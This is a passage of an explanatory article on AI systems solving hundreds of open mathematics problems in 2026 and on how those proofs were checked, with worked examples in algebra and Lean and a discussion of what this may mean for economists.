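# AI's solutions to hundreds of open mathematics problems, and whether economics is next

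## Background: two fields and the events of 2026

In 2026 artificial intelligence (AI) solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, precisely stated questions that nobody had answered. The most famous answers came late in the year. In September OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a solution to a question about fluid flow that carried a million-dollar prize. It released hundreds of further results in October. In November AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers from 1859.

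By then economists were debating whether they were next. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, a lecture to the economics department at Emory University, began with the crisis among mathematicians and then asked whether research assistants, graduate students and professors of economics were next. *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, by the economist and blogger Cowen (2026), had already drawn the parallel in September. He wrote that in some near future fewer economists may carry their field's ways of thinking in their heads, since a machine will supply the right answer. He found that disturbing but still expected enormous benefits for economic science. Jason Furman of Harvard, once President Obama's chief economist, described his colleagues' mood as "some combination of excitement, angst and confusion" to the Axios reporter Irwin (2026), in *AI economic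 research is getting really good*. Furman also made strong claims for what AI could do in government, and three days later Irwin (2026), in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance*, gathered replies from people who had worked in government.

### Open problems, conjectures and proofs

Mathematicians mainly produce proofs. A proof is a chain of steps leading to the statement being proved, in which each step follows logically from the assumptions or from something already proved. A statement with a proof is called a theorem, and it holds without exception. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have good reason to believe but nobody has proved. A single case where it fails, called a counterexample, is enough to disprove it.

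The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39. At n = 40 it gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41, so the claim that it gives a prime for every whole number is false, despite forty successes in a row.

The planar unit distance problem, which an AI model settled in May 2026, is similar but far harder. In 1946 Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of such problems, asked how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A suitably rescaled grid does a little better, with n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. Since log log n grows without limit, though very slowly, C/log log n shrinks towards zero, and the count grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that the maximum is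 n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) stands for any quantity that goes to zero as n grows.

The conjecture concerns how the maximum number of pairs grows with n, so refuting it required an infinite family of arrangements, which the model found. OpenAI (2026) reported that for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Because δ does not shrink as n grows, the conjecture is false. The exact maximum remains unknown. The best upper limit, from 1984, is proportional to n^(4/3), an exponent of about 1.333 compared with Sawin's 1.014.

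### Language models and agents

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and to work through a problem at length before answering. ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models. In the simplest use, a person types a question, reads the reply and asks again.

Ernest Ryu, then a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked this way in October 2025. His problem concerned a fast method for finding the lowest point of a function, which Yurii Nesterov devised in 1983. Nobody had been able to prove that the method always settles at that point rather than overshooting and swinging back and forth forever. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, ChatGPT kept giving Ryu wrong proofs, but the steps before the error were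 often correct and sometimes useful. He checked each attempt, kept the good parts and fed them back to ChatGPT. After about 12 hours of work over three days he had a proof for a simplified version, and a few days later he had the full result.

An AI agent carries out most of that loop without a person. It is a language model with a task and a set of tools, such as a search engine and a place to run code. The model picks a step, carries it out, reads the result and picks the next one, for hours if need be. Many agents can also work on one problem together and exchange messages. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, describes building a system of this general kind for economics. It needs only a brief instruction and delivers a finished economics paper after two to ten hours of work.

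### What economists do

Economic theory looks a lot like mathematics because it derives conclusions from stated assumptions by proof. In 1961, for example, William Vickrey analyzed an auction in which everyone submits a sealed bid and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. He proved that a bidder can never do better than to bid exactly what the object is worth to them.

The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the object is worth $100 to you, and call the highest rival bid p. If p is below 100, a bid of $100 wins and you gain 100 − p. Any other winning bid gives the same gain, because your own bid does not set the price, and a losing bid gives you nothing. If p is above 100, a bid of $100 loses and you pay nothing, while winning would mean paying more than the object is worth. If p is exactly 100, you gain nothing whether you win or lose. The proof uses no data, and it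 does not show whether real bidders behave this way.

Empirical economics instead estimates quantities and causal effects from data. In April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania did not change its own. David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed about 400 fast-food restaurants in the two states before and after the increase, and published the results in 1994. Average employment per restaurant, with part-timers counted as fractions, rose by about 0.6 workers in New Jersey and fell by about 2.2 in Pennsylvania. They estimated the effect of the higher minimum wage as the difference between those two changes, a gain of roughly 2.8 workers per restaurant.

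That number is a causal effect only if New Jersey's restaurants would have followed the same path as Pennsylvania's without the raise. Nobody can observe that, so the assumption needs an argument. Economists use "identification" to mean the assumptions and design that allow a statistical estimate to be read as a causal effect, and they spend much of their seminars arguing about it. The data can also be wrong. David Neumark and William Wascher later collected payroll records from restaurants in the two states and found that employment in New Jersey had fallen relative to Pennsylvania. Card and Krueger answered with government records that showed little effect in either direction. Vickrey's theorem is not open to this kind of dispute, because anyone who doubts it can go through the cases again.

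Many people usually contribute to an empirical economics paper. Research assistants, often recent graduates who plan to do a doctorate, clean the data, write the code and run the first estimates. The economists leading the project choose the question and the design, and write up the findings as a working paper, which they circulate before any journal has accepted it. Colleagues criticize it at seminars. A journal editor then sends it to referees, other economists who advise anonymously on whether to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. This can take years, and other researchers may cite the working paper in the meantime. Many journals also require a replication package, the data and code needed to rerun the analysis. Referees seldom rerun it themselves, although some journals employ a data editor who does. According to *ECO 7377*, a lecture note for doctoral students in economics, AI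 tools already have a place in many parts of this work.

Economists in government write for a different reader and on much shorter deadlines. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, has a staff of about 35. Around ten are senior economists, many of them professors on leave, and roughly another ten are junior staff, often planning or partway through a doctorate. As a junior staff member there in the Clinton years, Furman wrote short analyses and memos on new economic data, drafted reports, and helped with the administration's forecast and his bosses' speeches. As chair under Obama, he spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the president, testifying to Congress and talking to academics.

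### From the Olympiad to Navier–Stokes

The run of results that unsettled both fields began at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for teenagers with six very hard problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, each worth seven points. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reported that two of the company's systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems in July 2024 and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People first translated the problems by hand into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof line by line.

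A year later, in July 2025, a version of Google's Gemini worked mostly without that help. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, and it finished within the contest's time limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that it solved five of the six problems for 35 points, a gold-medal score that the contest's coordinators certified. OpenAI had announced the same score on the same five problems two days earlier, as Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.

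Olympiad problems, however hard, have known answers, and according to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians did not take the medals as proof that AI would matter for research. The unit distance result of May 20, 2026 was much harder to dismiss. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* described Erdős's question as both simple to explain and mathematically deep, and generations of specialists had tried to answer it. OpenAI's staff were testing a general-purpose model, not one built for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős problems when it produced a proof for this one, which outside mathematicians then checked. The proof used algebraic number theory, a field far from discrete geometry. Thomas Bloom, one of the checkers, asked himself whether mathematicians now understood discrete geometry better, and his answer was "a moderated yes".

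On August 1 OpenAI published ten more results, all from an internal version of its next major model. The problems came from across mathematics and theoretical computer science. They included how densely equal balls can fill a space of many dimensions and how hard it is to find even roughly the nearest point of a lattice, which bears on cryptography. The main result on each problem had not improved for at least a decade. Finding all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 in computing at OpenAI's prices, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then rewrote each argument in Lean.

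The solution to the Navier–Stokes problem followed on September 8. The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers and weather forecasters rely on them. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without bound in a finite time. Smithsonian Magazine described the task as proving that the equations' solutions are always smooth or finding one case where they are not.

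OpenAI's staff set separate groups of agents to work on each answer. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), they began on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone else had solved two of the Clay problems. Nearly 100 agents first solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. The staff then moved agents over from other problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful ideas between the groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once. It found its answer 88 hours after the start, and another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. The answer was a breakdown, in which a vortex spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, speeding up without limit while its total energy stays finite. An OpenAI researcher put the computing cost at several million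 dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. That is far more than the $2,000 of August.

According to Quanta Magazine, the agents' winning approach leaned heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had spent years on a way to make the equations break down by building an infinite cascade of well-behaved solutions. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic also leaned heavily on that work for their results on the Euler equations, which they produced with AI and announced about twelve hours before OpenAI's release. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from what the pair had typed into its products. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication, but that it could not rule out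 that anonymized data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the European Mathematical Society called the solution a milestone and stressed that mathematicians and AI models had produced it together.

Another caveat is that the September proof depends on a smooth outside force acting on the fluid, which the Clay problem as written allows. Most experts leave this force out when they state the problem, because they had assumed it made no difference. Some mathematicians will therefore probably call the solution a loophole, according to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*. The proof does not settle whether a fluid can break down in the same way without that force.

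## The record of solved problems

On October 6, four weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers online. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes them as new results from an unreleased model and says the company took advice on the release from an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study. The papers are in openai/math, a public GitHub repository, along with Lean versions of many of the proofs and some details of how the model found them.

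### The October release in numbers

OpenAI released 722 papers sorted into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Each group counts as one result, so the average result takes up about two papers. News reports used both numbers for the size of the release.

OpenAI said that each of the 372 results either resolves an open problem or makes substantial progress on one, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis for the research site Paradigm 3, reports OpenAI's breakdown. The company counts 63% of the problems, about 234, as fully solved. In another 27%, about 100, the model solved only special cases, as if someone had tried to prove a claim about all whole numbers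 but proved it just for the even ones. In the remaining 38 or so, the progress took some other form, presumably a better bound on a quantity whose exact value is still unknown.

Only 78 of the 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples. This matters because a computer can sometimes find a counterexample by trying an enormous number of cases, and a sceptic might suspect that AI does mathematics mostly that way. The other results are general arguments, which have to cover infinitely many cases at once. (The division isn't perfectly clean, since some counterexamples take as much theory as a proof. The unit distance result of May was one of those.)

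The problems came from most broad areas of mathematics, and from theoretical computer science and quantum computing. The next day, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, listed his favourites in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). They included a faster way to multiply very large numbers, a limit on what certain simple quantum circuits can compute, and a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no fast method can improve even slightly on the standard approximation, assuming, as nearly everyone does, that P ≠ NP. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her.

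Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, whereas the Navier–Stokes solution used thousands of agents. OpenAI said the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive subscription service. At that average, all 372 results would take about 1,100 hours, or a month and a half of one ChatGPT Pro session running continuously. Outsiders can say less about how the model worked, because OpenAI published the prompts and condensed summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs.

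### The success rate and the cost of a solution

The model attempted about 4,000 research problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026), so it made progress on 9.3% of them and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues call this insanely impressive but note that OpenAI reported a 45% success rate in an earlier announcement. Comparing the two rates requires knowing how hard each set of problems was. OpenAI's October announcement mentions statistics on the number of attempts, but no list of the roughly 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress.

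Leech and colleagues also convert the three hours into money. They estimate between $100 and $1,000 per result, and call the estimate very, very rough. It covers only the attempts that worked. The cost of a full solution should also include the failures, which requires an assumption about what they cost. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each of the 234 full solutions.

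| | Number | Share of attempts | Cost of each at $100 per attempt | Cost of each at $1,000 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | about 4,000 | 100% | $100 | $1,000 |
| Results of any kind | 372 | 9.3% | about $1,100 | about $11,000 |
| Full solutions | about 234 | about 6% | about $1,700 | about $17,000 |

The assumption could be wrong. Failures cost more than successes if the model worked on hopeless problems until it ran out of time, and less if it gave up early. If failures cost twice as much as successes, the range becomes roughly $3,300 to $33,000. The calculation also leaves out the training of the model and the time of the people who chose the problems and prepared the release. Still, even $17,000 is well below what an American university pays a postdoctoral researcher for a year, and a year's work on a problem of this kind usually ends without a solution.

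Willison (2026), in *1st August 2026*, had already noted that when OpenAI published its ten results in August, it did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success. He also understood the company's figure of $2,000 as the price of each solution, not of all ten together. On that reading, the August price per solution, excluding failed attempts, was above Leech and colleagues' range for October, though OpenAI gave the $2,000 only as an upper limit.

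### Three of the October results

The most celebrated paper in the release concerns prime numbers. Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a nineteenth-century formula predicts quite well how many there are below any given number. How far the true count can stray from the prediction depends on where the Riemann zeta function equals zero. For numbers s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. Mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and so correspond to points on a plane. Apart from some zeros that mathematicians understand completely, all the zeros lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the zeros in the strip lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

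Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at each edge of the strip, which gets thinner higher up. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Since the zeros are symmetric about the centre line, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so a quarter of the strip is empty. The number of primes below x therefore differs from the prediction by at most about x^(7/8), ignoring factors that grow much more slowly. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24, and the new bound limits the error there to the order of 10^21. The full Riemann hypothesis would reduce that to about 10^12.

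Mathematicians call this weaker statement the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who had not thought anyone would ever prove something so strong without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. They were less impressed by the originality of the 199-page paper, which describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. OpenAI says the result did not come from the standard procedure, so the proof probably took far more than three hours of computing.

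Another paper settles a version of a question that David Hilbert asked in 1900. The question is whether a computer could follow a single method to find out, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, whether a solution exists. One such equation is y² = x³ − 2, which has a solution in whole numbers (x = 3, y = 5) and another in fractions (x = 129/100, y = 383/1000). Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such method exists for whole-number solutions. They expected the same answer for fractions but could not prove it. The obvious route was to find a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, because a method for fractions would then also work for whole numbers, which is impossible. Nobody found such a formula. The model's 62-page proof does not need one, but it relies on two other new papers in the same release,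 which nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release.

The third example is the speed of multiplying two square matrices, or tables of numbers, which is a very common calculation. The method taught in school needs about n³ steps for matrices with n rows and n columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81, and over the next half century researchers lowered the exponent to about 2.37. OpenAI's model lowered it to 9/4, or 2.25, using a completely different approach. For matrices with a million rows, this reduces the number of steps on paper from roughly 10^14.2 to 10^13.5, but these figures leave out constant factors that can be enormous.

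In an update to his post, Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results. The new method for multiplying large numbers, for example, replaces a factor of log n in the running time with that factor raised to a power of about 0.9999999999999. For numbers with a trillion digits this would save less than one step in a trillion, but it breaks a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. Aaronson expects practical value to come later, once people have understood the ideas in the papers and tried them on other things.

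### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

On October 26 OpenAI announced a proof of half of another Millennium problem, which concerns Yang-Mills theory. In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down the type of equations that physicists now use for the forces inside the atomic nucleus. Physicists have calculated with the theory for decades, and their predictions agree with experiments. But they rely on approximations, such as replacing continuous space and time with a grid of points and then making the grid finer. No one had proved that in four dimensions (three of space and one of time) the answers settle down to a single consistent theory. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) discusses what it means to prove that such a theory "exists". OpenAI's model proved existence for the "pure" theory, which contains the force-carrying particles but no matter. The Clay Mathematics Institute also asks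 for a proof of the "mass gap", meaning that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero. That half was still open in late November.

OpenAI took this proof, unasked, to a committee of five theoretical and mathematical physicists. David Gross, a Nobel laureate in physics, chairs the committee, and another member, Arthur Jaffe, wrote the Clay Institute's official description of the problem with Edward Witten. OpenAI's claim went further than the pure theory. Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics' *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* mentions quantum chromodynamics, which adds quarks, and completions of the Standard Model of particle physics.

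The committee decided to check the proof before anyone else could see it, which annoyed many mathematicians. It did not put the pure Yang–Mills proof online until November 10, as Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. Two weeks later, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) gave the committee's verdict. The theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the model had constructed Yang–Mills theory rather than some other theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Douglas and colleagues also complained that OpenAI's submission did not properly credit the earlier work the construction rests on. On the same day they released everything else OpenAI had sent them, marked as unassessed, so their approval covers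 only the pure theory.

The complaint about credit affects how to interpret the achievement. If a model completes a construction that people had worked on for years, the solution is still new, but it is weaker evidence of what the model could do in an area where nobody had done the earlier work. The same applies to the Navier–Stokes solution, which built on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

### The Riemann hypothesis

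The October bound on the zeros of the zeta function was superseded within 45 days. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a four-page note on his website announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and he published the formal proof the same day (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). He had worked with internal Claude models. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) writes that the Lean code is 17.4 million lines long and that Alpöge's result is the generalized hypothesis, which makes the same claim for a family of related functions. Mathematicians can use these functions to count primes of a particular kind, such as those that end in 7.

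The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Over the past century, mathematicians have published many theorems that assume it is true, and now that it has been proved, those theorems hold unconditionally.

It is harder to say how much of the proof is Alpöge's and how much is Claude's. Alpöge wrote that he had discovered it "working with Claude", in an announcement quoted in Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* (2026). The answer could affect who receives the Clay Institute's million-dollar prize. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the prize rules date from before AI and that the institute had not yet decided who should get the money, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page that collects AI news.

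Two more results followed within days. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s, and OpenAI released another later that day with a slightly weaker bound, as Aaronson (2026) described in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture concerns two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the first row is a, b and the second row is c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both are sums of a huge number of products. The minus signs in the determinant let so much cancel that a computer can find it quickly, but nobody has found a comparable shortcut for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that there is none, in the sense that the number of additions and multiplications needed for an n-by-n table grows faster than any fixed power of n. Computer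 scientists have treated this as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem, the central question of their field.

The next evening, OpenAI proved that the matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4 from October is the best possible. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) says this surprised him more than the October result. Many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that the true exponent was 2. He had doubted that, but had not expected a proof that it is higher than 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP.

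### What a count can measure

The number of problems solved in 2026 varies widely depending on which ones are counted. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems before 2026, and Pagel counts two more solved that year. On the website Left to Solve, volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems and solved about 2,000 smaller ones in a few weeks, according to Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026).

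A better measure would take importance into account. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) attempts this. Its author, Damon Binder, works on AI risk at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. He uses a ranked list of the 300 most important problems and looks at when each was solved and by whom. According to Techno | Phil | oSoph's report of his findings, 95 of the 300 were solved in 2026, 88 of them by AI systems or people working with AI and seven by people working without it. Binder then extended the earlier pace of human progress in a straight line to estimate how long mathematicians would have needed without AI. He found that about 25 years of progress had taken place in six months, about fifty times the normal speed. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that AI would speed up research about tenfold.

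The figure of 25 years is a rough estimate. It implies that people used to solve about three and a half problems a year, since 88 problems stand for 25 years. But people solved seven on their own in 2026, and at that pace 88 problems would take them less than 13 years, though one year is a small sample. The true figure could also be higher than 25 years, because a straight line assumes that the problems still open in 2026 were no harder than the ones already solved, and many were probably open because they were harder. Either way the acceleration is very large, but reasonable people could disagree about its exact size.

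Leech and colleagues estimate that the October release includes apparent proofs for 90 of the "top 500" open problems. If each of the 90 corresponds to one result, about three quarters of the 372 results concern less prominent questions. The ranking comes from ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). Language models compared the problems' importance in pairs, using criteria such as fame, reach across fields and practical impact, and a statistical model turned the comparisons into ranks. ProofAtlas warns that the ranking is not an expert consensus. The word "solved" can also be ambiguous, since the list marks 238 of the 500 problems as open and 243 as open with special cases solved.

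Even a carefully kept list can give a misleading count. Thomas Bloom maintains a website of Erdős's problems, and 111 of them changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. But mathematicians had solved some of those years earlier, as Quanta Magazine notes, and someone had only found or checked the old proof. Double counting is another risk. Valiant's conjecture has two proofs, which came from two companies on the same day. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a separate achievement in October, became a minor consequence of a bigger theorem in November. The proof about equations in fractions depends on two other papers from the same release, so an error in one of them could invalidate more than one solution.

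OpenAI chose the 4,000 questions behind the 9.3% success rate, so mathematicians can't use the rate to estimate the chance that the model will solve a problem from their own research. That problem may be harder or easier than OpenAI's selection, or not yet precise enough to attempt. OpenAI's problems were all precisely stated from the start, so none of the counts cover the work of finding the right definitions and a question worth asking, which is much of what mathematicians do.

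OpenAI chose which problems to try, which might explain a high success rate, but it can't explain the solutions to the many problems that specialists had long tried and failed to solve. These include the Unique Games Conjecture, which Khot proposed in 2002, and a question Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007 about building quantum operations with the help of a classical lookup table. The model's answer to the 2007 question was the opposite of what most experts expected. Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the October results to be worthy of a Fields Medal, the highest honour for a mathematician under 40.

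## How the mathematical results were checked

A count of solved problems is accurate only if the proofs are correct. The October release alone contained far more papers than specialists can referee at their usual pace. A computer had already checked the proofs in some of them, which is possible because checking a proof can take much less work than finding one.

Factoring a whole number is also harder than checking the factors. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,051 by hand means trying one divisor after another, but anyone who has the answer, 83 × 97, can confirm it with a single multiplication. The gap is far wider for proofs. If a proof takes 30 steps, with 20 plausible moves at each step, there are about 10^39 possible sequences, but a checker has to go through only the 30 steps of one of them. Good mathematicians and good AI models don't search blindly, but they still spend most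 of their time on ideas that fail.

Checking a proof is easy only if the proof leaves nothing out, and ordinary proofs leave out many steps that their authors expect a specialist to fill in. In 2013 Harald Helfgott, a mathematician based in France, announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, as in 11 = 3 + 3 + 5. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the first version had problems, and the repaired argument grew to more than 500 pages.

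### A counterexample anyone can check

The Jacobian conjecture is the best case to work through, because an AI model helped to settle it and the whole check fits on a page. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example turns (x, y) into (x, y + x²). Another polynomial map undoes it by turning (x, y) into (x, y − x²).

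To see whether a map can be undone near a given point, mathematicians make a square table of how fast each output changes with each input, and take its determinant. This number, the Jacobian determinant, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around the point. In the example, the rows are (1, 0) and (2x, 1), so the determinant is 1 everywhere. If the determinant is not zero at a point, two different inputs very close to that point can't give the same output.

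The conjecture dates from 1939. It states that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then polynomial formulas can undo the map as a whole. With one variable this is easy to prove. With more variables it resisted everyone until July 19, 2026, when Levent Alpöge found a counterexample with three variables. He was using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 during the World Cup final, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. His announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. The map turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

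```
A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The easier check is that different inputs give the same output. At (0, 0, −1/4) every term containing x or y vanishes, so the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2) the product xy is −3/2, so both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, and the formulas give:

```
A = −13/16 + 9/16        = −1/4
B = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8   = 0
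C = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2       = 0
```

The map also sends (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). No formula can undo the map, because all three points give the same output.

The other check is that the determinant is constant. At (0, 0, −1/4) the rows of the table are 0, 0, 1, then −3/4, 1, 0, then 2, 0, 0, and the determinant is −2. To show that it is −2 everywhere, it helps to write u for 1 + xy and w for u²z + y²(4 + 3xy). The map then becomes much shorter:

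```
A = uw
B = y + 3xw
C = (2x + x²y − x³w) / u²     (wherever u is not 0)
```

Now do the map in two stages. The first stage replaces z with w and leaves x and y alone, which multiplies volumes by u². The second stage goes from x, y and w to A, B and C. Writing t for xy and s for x²w, its determinant is the following expression divided by u³:

```
(2 − 3s − ts)(3s − 1 − t) + 3s(2s − 3 − t) + (1 + t)(3s² − ts)
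```

When the expression is multiplied out, every term containing s cancels, leaving −2 − 2t, or −2u. The second stage therefore has determinant −2/u², and multiplying that by the first stage's determinant, u², gives −2. The short formula for C does not work where u is 0, but the determinant of the original map is a polynomial and therefore continuous, so it is −2 there too.

That is the whole disproof, but finding the map was harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao explains why a brute-force search would probably have missed it. The highest-degree formula in the map has degree seven. Three general formulas of that degree have 120 adjustable coefficients each, or 360 in total, but the determinant has 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term, and all of them must be zero. (Tao wrote 1,299, but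 the error doesn't affect his argument.)

Other people confirmed the map by computer within about a day. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean, to confirm the determinant and the three points that the map sends to the same point. They also extended the result to every higher number of variables, by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged. None of this covers the two-variable case, which Tao noted in July was still open.

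### What Lean does

Most proofs involve more than a page of algebra, but Lean makes it possible to check them mechanically too. The author states the theorem in Lean's language and then writes the proof as a series of commands. Lean expands the commands into elementary steps, and a small core program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the stated assumptions or something already proved. Because the core program checks every step, a mistake elsewhere in Lean, or by the AI model that wrote the commands, normally cannot cause Lean to accept a false theorem.

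Here is a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat)
    (hm : ∃ a, m = 2 * a) (hn : ∃ b, n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first three lines are the statement. `Nat` means a whole number from zero up, and ∃ means "there exists". The claim is that if m and n are each twice some whole number, then so is m + n. The two `obtain` lines name the halves a and b. The last line gives a + b as half of the sum and justifies it by the rule that 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b. If that line had used a × b instead, Lean would have stopped there with an error.

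Lean also lets authors postpone a step by writing `sorry` in its place. The file still runs, but with a warning, so readers check for any remaining `sorry` before they trust a proof. Quartz (2026) reported that none of the ten formal proofs in OpenAI's August release contained one.

For decades, formal proofs were laborious to write. A sentence that a specialist reads in ten seconds can take hours to formalize. In autoformalization, an AI model does this work by writing a piece of Lean code, running it, and using the error messages to revise it until the file passes. This was unreliable until recently. The formal versions of 26 mathematics textbooks that Meta published in May 2026 were full of errors, according to Quanta Magazine. By early September, a swarm of Anthropic's agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code, and experts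 concluded that it worked. On November 9, Anthropic's researchers said the same job now took 30 hours.

The startup Axiom Math later formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans tens of thousands of pages. It found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers, so the human literature is not an error-free standard. Helfgott's theorem about three primes also got a formal proof, on November 10, thirteen years after he announced it.

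### Why a person still has to read the statement

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the file. It has no access to what the mathematician meant. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Suppose someone sets out to disprove it for cubes and forgets the word "positive":

```lean
theorem fermat_is_false : ∃ a b c : Nat, a^3 + b^3 = c^3 :=
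  ⟨0, 1, 1, rfl⟩
```

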